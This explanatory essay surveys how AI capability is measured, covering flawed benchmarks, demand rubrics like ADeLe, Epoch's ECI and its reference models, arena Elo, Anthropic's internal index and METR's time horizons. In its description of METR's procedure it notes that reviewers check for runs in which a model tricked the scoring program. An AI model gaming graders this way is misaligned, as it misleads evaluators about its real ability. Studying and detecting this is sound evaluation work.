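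Some items are faulty. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. In *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, 2026, Stewart announced Epoch's program of benchmark reviews. Two weeks later, Epoch had four new verdicts, one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked the information to judge four other benchmarks. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but a map builder can't assume that a well-known benchmark is sound.

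NAEP's selection rules would remove some flawed items. If an item's test rejects correct solutions, stronger models fail it about as often as weaker ones, so its curve is too flat to qualify. The same happens when success depends mostly on whether a model has seen the answer. The rules don't catch items that leak after selection, and they don't show what was wrong with the items they remove, so someone still has to read the failed attempts.

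Another problem is finding enough hard items. When Epoch launched the fourth tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, Astra had solved the last problem in the set that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Solved problems are still useful for the lower part of a map, just as NAEP keeps easy questions to describe low scores. But the top of the map needs problems that the best models usually fail, and IRT can't place a problem that every model fails, because the data show only that it lies somewhere above the strongest model. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives this as a reason to look for measures of difficulty that don't depend on anyone having solved the item.

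### Rating items by what they demand

Zhou and colleagues estimate an item's difficulty from its content, using 18 rubrics they wrote. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal expression and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which make it hard without making it deep. Each rubric has levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example items per level. The levels are loosely based on how rare the ability is among people.

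In a classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question is where Sally will look for the marble. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings that form a test battery called ADeLe. A model's ability on each of the 18 scales is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. An ability of 4 means that the model solves about half of these items at level 4.

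Rating models and problems on the same set of scales can explain results that a general score leaves unexplained. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. Typical GSM8K problems rate 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, respectively, and the model solved 90.5% of them. It solved 13.3% of the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with many ratings of 4 and 5 in that half. On GPQA, a set of science questions, it solved 59.1%. These questions require easier reasoning than the easy half of OlymMATH, where the model solved 61.8%, but they also require a lot of scientific knowledge.

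Because the levels come from the items, an ability estimate should stay the same when the mix of questions changes. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in a preprint with Llama-3.1-405B and about 3,800 items in which knowledge of natural science is the main demand. The model answered 62% correctly and has an ability of 4.3. If the 699 hardest items were repeated 500 times each, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Adding other models doesn't affect its ability either. ECI scores, however, can change when other models are added. For example, o3 scores about 144 in Epoch AI's 2025 table and 147 in a later one. The items on a map would therefore have to move too whenever Epoch refits the index.

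Five people rated samples of 50 items for each rubric, with three raters per item, and then met to settle disagreements of two levels or more. Before the meeting, their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index that is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for ratings as scattered as random ones. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86 and was at least 0.75 on every rubric. These figures are good, but all five raters co-wrote the paper and knew what the rubrics were meant to capture.

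A stricter test is whether the ratings predict which items a model will solve. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the 18 ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen item the model solved above a randomly chosen item it failed. Random guessing scores 0.5, as does a benchmark's average, because it assigns every item the same chance of success. The predictor scored 0.84 on items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model they trained on the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones.

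The predicted probabilities were also accurate on the whole, with an average error of about one percentage point for familiar tasks and four for new benchmarks. These results support the ratings more than they support the 18 ability scores. Each predictor was trained on thousands of a model's own results, so a reader with only the ability profile would make less accurate predictions.

The ratings could help the experts who write descriptions for an item map, because a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what makes it hard. MedCalcBench is named for medical calculation, but of the demands that Zhou and colleagues rated, only attention, the ability to find the relevant details in a long patient record, was both substantial and varied across the benchmark. A task's length can also mislead experts. If a task requires ten correct additions, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will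 pass only about 60% of the time. The task would sit well above a single addition on an item map, and an expert might mistakenly describe it as more advanced arithmetic.

Ratings could also place items that no model has solved. Zhou and colleagues point to an old extension of IRT, the linear logistic test model, which computes an item's difficulty from its demands:

D = m + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w₁₈q₁₈

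The q's are the item's ratings, and the constant m and the weights w come from items that models have already attempted. An index builder could estimate the weights on the ECI scale and then predict where a new problem would fall before testing any model on it.

The rubrics would limit this at the top of the scale. Level 5 covers everything from 5 upwards, and the battery has very few good items there. Some of the 15 models already had abilities above 5, which means Zhou and colleagues extended the fitted curves past the hardest level they could rate. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o1, has an ECI of about 143, more than 30 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Zhou and colleagues say the scales will need higher levels.

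### From item demands to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, adapted the method to assess how well a model suits a kind of work. They wrote new rubrics for 18 capabilities, including planning, working memory and empathy, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate 19,535 benchmark items. They also surveyed 410 workers, who picked the five most important activities in their jobs and divided 100 points among the capabilities that each activity needs most.

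The two models' ratings agreed less consistently than those in ADeLe. On two capabilities, one of them remembering to do something later, the ratings were almost unrelated, and Prunty and colleagues dropped both. For the other 16, the rank correlations ran from 0.38 to 0.81, though the ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items, even for the capabilities with weaker correlations. Most items are rated at the low levels (for language, 97% are rated 1 or 2), so raters can give nearly every item a similar level without agreeing on which items are harder. An item map depends on the order of the items by difficulty, so correlations are the more relevant check, and the agreement index used for ADeLe doesn't measure them.

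Prunty and colleagues then merged the 16 capabilities into eight, because items that demand one often demand several others. They profiled six models and combined the profiles with the workers' points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, from coding to building rapport, and Gemini 3 Flash consistently came second. The profiles were therefore little more useful than a single ranking for choosing a model. They were more useful for showing strengths and weaknesses that the models share, such as good factual memory and poor reasoning about objects and actions.

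An employer can't use the scores to determine whether a model would succeed at a task, because workers rated how important a capability is to their work, not how much of it the work requires. The ratings therefore don't set a minimum level that a model must reach. To check the method, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 test-takers with known abilities and recovered those abilities well, with an average correlation of 0.84. But they generated the simulated answers with the same formulas they used to analyze them. They acknowledge that this tests the statistics, not whether the profiles match what happens in real jobs.

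### Computing difficulty

Hernández-Orallo's test, C-test ONE, does without ratings altogether. Each item is a sequence to continue, such as H, H, L, B, B, C, the first letters of the symbols of the chemical elements. Its difficulty depends on how much help a small language model, the reference machine, needs to continue it correctly:

difficulty in bits = bits in the cheapest hint that works + log₂(tokens the machine generates)

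The number of bits in a hint depends on how predictable its words are to the machine given the sequence, so "chemical elements" takes few bits in this example and a string of arbitrary numbers takes many. Suppose a working hint takes at least 30 bits and the machine then generates 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The second term is 10, so the item has a difficulty of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of finding the answer by a systematic search. If the machine needs no hint, the difficulty is just the second term.

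The procedure can use a small reference machine to certify items that stronger models fail, because checking a rule is easier than discovering it. Another model invents a rule and produces a sequence from it. The procedure then discards sequences that a rival rule of similar complexity would continue differently, and sequences that the reference machine can't continue even with hints. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 of 151 candidates passed.

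Hernández-Orallo gave them to 12 models, three times each. The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79. Without the formula's second term it was −0.78, so nearly all of the predictive power came from the cost of the hint. The models' abilities in bits correlated at 0.76 with their ECI scores, but only ten of the 12 have an ECI score. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.25 and 0.94.

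For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 12 models, the fitted success rate is above two-thirds up to 129 bits and below one-third from 190 bits. The hardest certified item is at 380 bits, so the scale extends far above the model's level, though few items are in that range. The length of the range depends heavily on the reference machine. With Phi-4, another model of the same size, it runs only from 178 to 187 bits, and with the smaller Qwen3-8B, no certified item is that hard for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test so far covers only sequences in English, with rules that draw mostly on Western culture.

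A score of 190 bits is no easier to interpret than an ECI of 174. But every item in C-test ONE starts as a rule in plain English, so a chart of each rule against its score in bits would already be an item map. New items could replace any that leaked, and readers could see from the rules what had become harder.

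## Fixing the scale by reference models

Fixing a scale by reference models only requires choosing two models and assigning each a score, whereas an item map requires results on individual questions and experts to study them. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the statistical fit determines every other ECI score. The two chosen scores can't be wrong, because they are definitions rather than estimates. They also don't describe what a model at 150 can do, so Epoch has no description to withdraw if a benchmark turns out to be flawed.

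People who have used both models can also judge a new model's lead against a step they have seen for themselves.

Reference models also keep scores fairly steady when the tests change. EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, added two benchmarks to its Intelligence Index in October and upgraded three others. Such a change can move a model's score on an index that averages test results, even if the model stays the same. When Epoch adds a harder benchmark, the fit gives that benchmark a higher difficulty, and GPT-5's score stays at 150.

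### Two points and a straight line

The fit first gives every model a raw score, on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary. Two reference models are enough to convert raw scores into ECI scores, because two points determine a straight line:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (x − s)/(g − s)

Here x is the model's raw score, s is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and g is GPT-5's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sonnet has a raw score of 1, GPT-5 has 3 and a new model has 5.4. The new model scores 4.4 above Sonnet, which is 2.2 times the gap between the reference models, so its ECI is 130 + 20 × 2.2 = 174.

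The new model is far outside the range that the reference models span, which magnifies any error in the gap between them. If GPT-5's true raw score is 3.2, the gap is 2.2, which is 10% larger than the estimate. The new model is then only two gaps above Sonnet, so its ECI should have been 170. If instead Sonnet's true raw score is 0.8, the gap is again 2.2, but the new model is also further from Sonnet, so its ECI should have been 171.8. Such errors have much less effect on the ECI of a model halfway between the reference models, which would drop from 140 to 139.1 with GPT-5 at 3.2.

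An error like this changes models' scores much more than the differences between them. If the gap were 10% larger because of GPT-5, Fable 5.2 would drop from 174 to 170 and Astra from 169 to 165.5, but Fable 5.2's lead would only shrink from 5 points to 4.5.

### Where the uncertainty goes

Epoch AI's Bayesian method produces thousands of draws, each a complete set of plausible raw scores for all the models. Epoch AI converts each draw to the ECI scale separately. One draw might have Sonnet at 1 and GPT-5 at 3, and another might have them at 0.9 and 3.3, but the conversion puts them at 130 and 150 both times, so neither model has any uncertainty on the ECI scale. Another model with a raw score of 5.4 in both draws would get 174 from the first and 167.5 from the second.

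The uncertainty about the reference models hasn't gone away. It has moved into the other models' intervals, which describe their positions relative to Sonnet and GPT-5. The same was true of Epoch's earlier method, which refitted the index to 500 random resamples of the data. These are some of its results from September 1, 2026, as published by Epoch AI:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
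| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | none |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | none |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Uncertainty intervals tend to be wider for models that score further from the reference models, but their width also depends on how many benchmarks a model took and how well the difficulty of those benchmarks matched its ability.

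Models close to 130 have lopsided intervals. GPT-4o (May 2024) scores 128.8 (interval 124.2 to 130.7), Llama 3.1-405B scores 129.0 (124.7 to 130.8), and Grok-2 scores 130.8 (125.8 to 131.9). All three intervals extend four to five points below the score but less than two points above it. A likely explanation is that Sonnet's raw score was uncertain, so whenever a resample put Sonnet higher, its neighbors all dropped together.

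Because models share this uncertainty, their intervals can overlap even when their order is nearly certain. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, although the two were only three points apart in October. In the September results, Claude Fable 5's interval was more than six points wide. Within any one draw, the conversion preserves the order of the models, so these probabilities don't depend on the choice of reference models.

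### What the names refer to

The Celsius scale once worked similarly, with the freezing and boiling points of water set at 0 and 100. But anyone can boil water again to check a thermometer. Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can't run it on new tests, so its place on the scale depends on existing results. People also forget what the model was like to use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reference model for a score of 130, came out in June 2024, so that score means little to someone who first tried AI in 2026.

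Epoch AI says it may revisit its reference points. It could fix GPT-5 at 150 and Fable 5.2 at 174 with hardly any change to published scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then have an uncertainty interval, and Fable 5.2 no longer would. The new pair would be more familiar, but the older comparisons would be no more certain.

Each name can also refer to several models with different scores. Epoch lists two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one from June 2024 at 130 and one from October 2024 at 134.3, a difference of about a fifth of the gap between the reference models. People who remember using "GPT-5" may have used GPT-5 nano, which scores 141.1, or GPT-5 Pro, which scores 150.3.

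Even a single version can run at several levels of reasoning effort. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigns 150 to GPT-5 at medium effort in its discussion, but a later Epoch AI table assigns 150 to "GPT-5 (high)". If GPT-5 scores one ECI point higher at high effort than at medium, assigning 150 to the high setting instead lowers a model at 174 by about two points. The difference between effort levels can be much larger than one point. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives Astra 57 at its maximum setting, 52 at medium and 43 at low.

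### Why old scores move

Every refit keeps the scores of the two reference models fixed but can change all the others. Between Epoch's older table and the one from September 2026, o3-pro fell from 148.8 to 147.5 and Grok 4 from 147.4 to 146.9. GPT-5.5 Pro, which is well above the upper reference point, moved more, from a first score of 159, as reported by the trade site Tech Jack Solutions, to 161.7 in September. That change equals more than two months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Extrapolation may have contributed to it, but so may a lack of early data, since new models tend to start with fewer results.

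Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 when Lee compared it with Astra, and 166 when Mantell and Stewart reported the standings on October 23. Epoch's switch to a Bayesian method is unlikely to have caused the rise, because Epoch didn't announce the method until November 11. Astra's scores support this, since they rose from 166 to 169 over the same period and were still at 169 after the switch.

The more likely cause is new data, which could be new results for the two models, new benchmarks or a revised gap between the reference models. If the estimated gap shrank by 6% or 7%, that alone would explain both rises. We can't tell from the scores which of these happened, but anyone who compared Fable 5.1's October score with Astra's earlier one would have wrongly concluded that the two models were tied.

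Choices of method can still matter for the strongest models. Epoch's Bayesian model can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch records it as 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticizes the index for depending on this choice. The IRT formula shows how such a small adjustment could have a large effect. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model with an expected score of 99.9% is 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one with 99.99% is 44 points above. A model's other results will pull its estimate back towards them. But reference models can't correct a distortion that affects only the top of the scale, because they set only the zero and the unit.

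### Arena scales

Arenas compare models directly. A judge sees two models' answers to the same task and picks the better one, and the Elo formula, which comes from chess, turns many such results into ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

As on the ECI, only the gap between two ratings matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. But the 400 in the Elo formula already sets the unit, so an arena needs only one reference model, which it can fix at a round number such as 1,000.

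The gap between two Elo ratings translates directly into an expected win rate. AA-3D is a leaderboard for 55 tasks in which models build interactive 3D scenes. In November, Fable 5.2 had a rating of 1,271 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,204, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). Under the usual formula, Fable 5.2 should therefore win about 60% of their contests. A five-point lead on the ECI can be interpreted this concretely only after someone chooses a benchmark and looks up its slope.

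However, winning 60% of contests doesn't show that either model builds good scenes. The reference model also becomes less useful as models improve. A model 800 points above it should win 99% of their contests, so further contests reveal little about the size of the gap. The arena then has to estimate the gap through a chain of models in between, and errors can build up. Epoch leaves arena ratings out of the ECI because the index's formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

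### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic has adapted the ECI for its own use, including on models it hasn't released. Its version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) The summary repeats the card's warning that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, because the internal and public data share few models and tests. An error in this small overlap would shift the internal results relative to the public ones.

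Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, reports that Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on AECI, Anthropic's own scale. Its score on Epoch's scale is 174. An unreleased Anthropic model scores 186.3 on AECI. Comparing that with Fable 5.2's Epoch score would suggest a lead of about 12 points, but the lead on AECI is only about seven.

This would matter if companies used capability scores as shared limits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies adopt "common limits". They would base the limits on pretraining loss (how well a model predicts text before its later training) and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. An index like the AECI could serve as a common limit only if the companies fitted their models together,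 with enough shared tests to link them.

Anthropic mainly needs the index to detect changes in the speed of its own progress, which doesn't require a common scale. For Mythos Preview, it fitted one line to the scores of earlier models and another to those of later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. This ratio is the same whatever zero and unit the scale uses, but it depended heavily on where the second line began. It was 1.9 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, 2.0 at Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.3 at Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the faster progress to human research, not to AI speeding up its own development.

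METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later estimated that AECI progress had become 1.9 times faster since October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders would struggle to check either conclusion because most of the benchmarks are internal, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

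### What comparisons can do without content

A scale like the ECI is enough for some purposes, even though 150 means only "as capable as GPT-5". Lee and Barry used a cybersecurity version of the ECI to estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (released in March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (released in April, 162). Lee and Barry concluded that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. They would have reached the same answer with any other zero and unit, and they didn't have to describe what a model at 160 can do.

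However, rankings of models are less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks than the distances between models are. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated models' quality from 4,605 benchmark scores to track the price of AI at constant quality, which fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Zhu then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training. The ranking of models barely changed, with an agreement of 0.998, but the distances between them did change, and the price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original estimate. That change matters to an economist measuring inflation, even though a buyer who only wants the best model could ignore it.

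Epoch can also make its scores more familiar by naming more than two models. A reader who has never used Claude 3.5 Sonnet may know Claude Opus 4.6, at 155, or GPT-5.5, at 159. These extra models would be landmarks whose scores have ordinary uncertainty intervals, so Epoch could replace them when other models become more familiar, without altering the scale.

Such a list fits beside an item map, and Epoch AI's benchmark curves already combine both kinds of information. A combined map could put Astra's name at 169, next to its success rate at Slay the Spire. People who haven't used Astra could still try the game, while those who have would also know how well it writes or follows instructions, which the game doesn't test.

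## Fixing the scale by how long tasks take people

A reference model means little to someone who never used it, but everyone knows how long an hour is. METR therefore scores each model by its time horizon, counted in the hours that skilled people need for a task. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. (The model itself usually finishes much faster.)

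Time already has a zero and a unit, so the scale needs no reference models. Ratios are meaningful because the zero is real, a task that takes no time. A four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour horizon, though it's debatable whether the model is twice as capable. Ratios between ECI scores have no meaning. Time horizons are also easier to understand, because even a manager who has never heard of item response theory has a fair idea of what a programmer can get done in an afternoon.

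METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure when models already beat experts on most exam-style problems, but people found it hard to say what the models could do. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. If the trend continued, in under five years AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task by themselves) would complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

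Forecasts in hours are easy to state and check. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she saw a one-in-five chance that it would be more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, concluded that she had been much too conservative. Even Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

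### From timed tasks to a horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a measurement takes one to two weeks. The method has five steps:

1. Collect self-contained tasks that a program can score. The shortest are as simple as looking up a fact. One of the longer ones, speeding up a Python program, takes a specialist about eight hours.
2. Pay skilled people to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.)
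3. Run the model six times on each task, and have reviewers check for runs in which it tricked the scoring program.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people need.
5. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula, where t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's horizon and b is the slope:

expected success = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

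The logarithms make each doubling of a task's length count as one step. Neither h nor b is known at the start, so the computer fits a straight line to the log-odds of success:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = A − b log₂ t

At p = 50% the left side is zero, which gives log₂ h = A/b.

METR's January 2026 estimate of h for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, and log₂ 214 is 7.74. The average slope in METR's original data was about 0.6. If GPT-5 has that slope, A is 0.6 × 7.74, or 4.64. For a 107-minute task, log₂ 107 is 6.74, so the log-odds of success are 4.64 − 0.6 × 6.74 = 0.6, or a 65% chance. The same calculation gives the other rows.

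| Time people need | GPT-5's expected success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 86% |
| 54 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour 47 minutes | 65% |
| 3 hours 34 minutes | 50% |
| 7 hours 8 minutes | 35% |
| 14 hours 16 minutes | 23% |

Success declines slowly. A task must be about five times shorter than the horizon before GPT-5's expected success reaches 80%.

The curve gives an average for tasks of a given length, but individual tasks vary a great deal. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it found that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. If human time were all that mattered, a model's repeated runs on a task should all have ended the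 same way about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time.

### Difficulty from a stopwatch

METR's curve is the IRT formula with log₂ h as the model's ability and log₂ t as the task's difficulty. The ECI estimates difficulty from the models' results, while METR sets it beforehand from how long people take, so only the ability and the slope are left to estimate.

Because human time sets each task's difficulty, METR can fit each model separately, so testing a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones. A task that every model fails still has a place on the scale, which ordinary IRT can't give it. METR's website also plots each task at its human time and colors it by a model's success rate, which makes the plot nearly an item map.

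Nguyen and Fithian call this "capability anchoring" and trace the general idea to the Lexile Framework, a scale for reading. In their view, Epoch AI, by contrast, can combine many benchmarks in the ECI because it doesn't need human times for them, but the resulting index is harder to interpret.

If difficulty is fixed in advance, the fit can't correct it. A task that takes people ten minutes counts as easy even if every model fails it. Nguyen and Fithian checked METR's assumption by also estimating difficulty from the models' results. Their estimates supported most of METR's scale, but tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for models. Accounting for this moved some model horizons in the 2 to 15 minute range outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

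### How much of the scale METR has timed

METR's first version, from March 2025, had 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They came from a set of short software tasks and two collections of longer ones, HCAST and RE-Bench. METR (2026) released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14.

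According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people attempted a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. The share is much higher among long tasks. In the eight-hour group, METR estimated the times for 26 of the 31 tasks and timed successful people on only 5. Timing people on every task would be expensive, since four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work even if everyone succeeds.

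The two versions often give the same model quite different horizons, shown here in minutes with their 95% intervals.

| Model | First version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon grew by 55% even though the model hadn't changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to chance and to the new tasks, which it thinks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. Older models' horizons fell and recent models' rose, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. In a separate note on the method's limits, METR (2026) acknowledges that it has never precisely defined the population of tasks its suite is meant to represent. A "one-hour task" doesn't mean quite the same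 thing in the two versions of the suite.

Horizon estimates also depend on how the data are analyzed. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. METR warned that analytic choices make more difference as fewer tasks remain that models can't do.

### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. By February 2026, METR (2026) considered even its enlarged suite nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because the longest tasks take people about 30 hours and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest. METR's David Rein, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

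In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Longer tasks are hard to make. METR and Epoch AI built a set called MirrorCode together, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished.

METR published its next major update on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research and concluded that their capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and others that should take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the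 news site The Information as reporting that the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A work week is about 40 hours, a level that Cotra had given a one-in-five chance of being passed by the end of the year. A 40-hour horizon is also far ahead of the original trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025. Going from one hour to 40 is 5.3 doublings, which would have taken until spring 2028.

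### Whose hours they are

METR hires baseliners who are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they are unfamiliar with the project, so METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as tasks a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

In its original study, METR also timed people on real issues from its own code repositories, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A two-hour horizon in contractors' time could therefore be only 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time. METR's charts give the horizon in contractors' time, but an employer comparing a model with an experienced member of staff needs it in maintainers' time.

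Pay can also affect the times. People on an hourly rate have little reason to hurry, while a bonus for finishing quickly gives them one but may also tempt them to give up on tasks that go badly. The times also depend on the tools people use. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to the WeirdML benchmark, but defines its baseliner as a median AI researcher working without AI, whereas METR let people use language models on the RE-Bench tasks. With today's AI tools, the same people would finish many of METR's two-hour tasks in less than two hours, and these shorter human times would lower the horizon of a model that hasn't changed.

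Averaging only the successful attempts can underestimate how long a task takes people. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in an hour, one finishes in four hours, and two give up after six. The geometric mean of the two successes is two hours, although three of the four people needed more than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's intervals also treat the human times as exact, and allowing for uncertainty in those times makes the intervals 14% wider.

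Differences between people create a larger uncertainty. If METR's baseliners were all faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual baseliners differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's 214-minute horizon could then be anywhere from about an hour and a half to eight hours.

The rate of progress is much less sensitive. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon is also twice as long, so the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with task length wouldn't cancel out this way. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, and models would have improved faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test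 this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

### Messier work and other fields

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with full instructions and a program that checks whether the result is right. METR found in its original study that agents do worse on messier tasks, and in later work that their performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole instead of running automatic tests. A horizon measured with automatic tests is therefore likely to be too long for work that someone has to review and use.

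In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents at AI companies were completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws. The agents were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgment or an understanding of what an opponent might do.

The November update tested models' judgment directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the new tests and said the results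 didn't surprise him.

The method can also be applied outside software, with care. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR fitted curves to benchmarks from several fields and found similar exponential growth in time horizons, but the horizons themselves differed widely. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model's two-hour horizon in software can't be used to predict its horizon in another field.

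METR excluded benchmarks on which human time predicted models' success too weakly. It considered the horizon meaningless if more than half of the models had a slope flatter than 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%, and a model that succeeds half the time at ten-hour tasks would need tasks of about 13 minutes to reach 80%. Video understanding was one field in which METR found only a weak link between human time and success.

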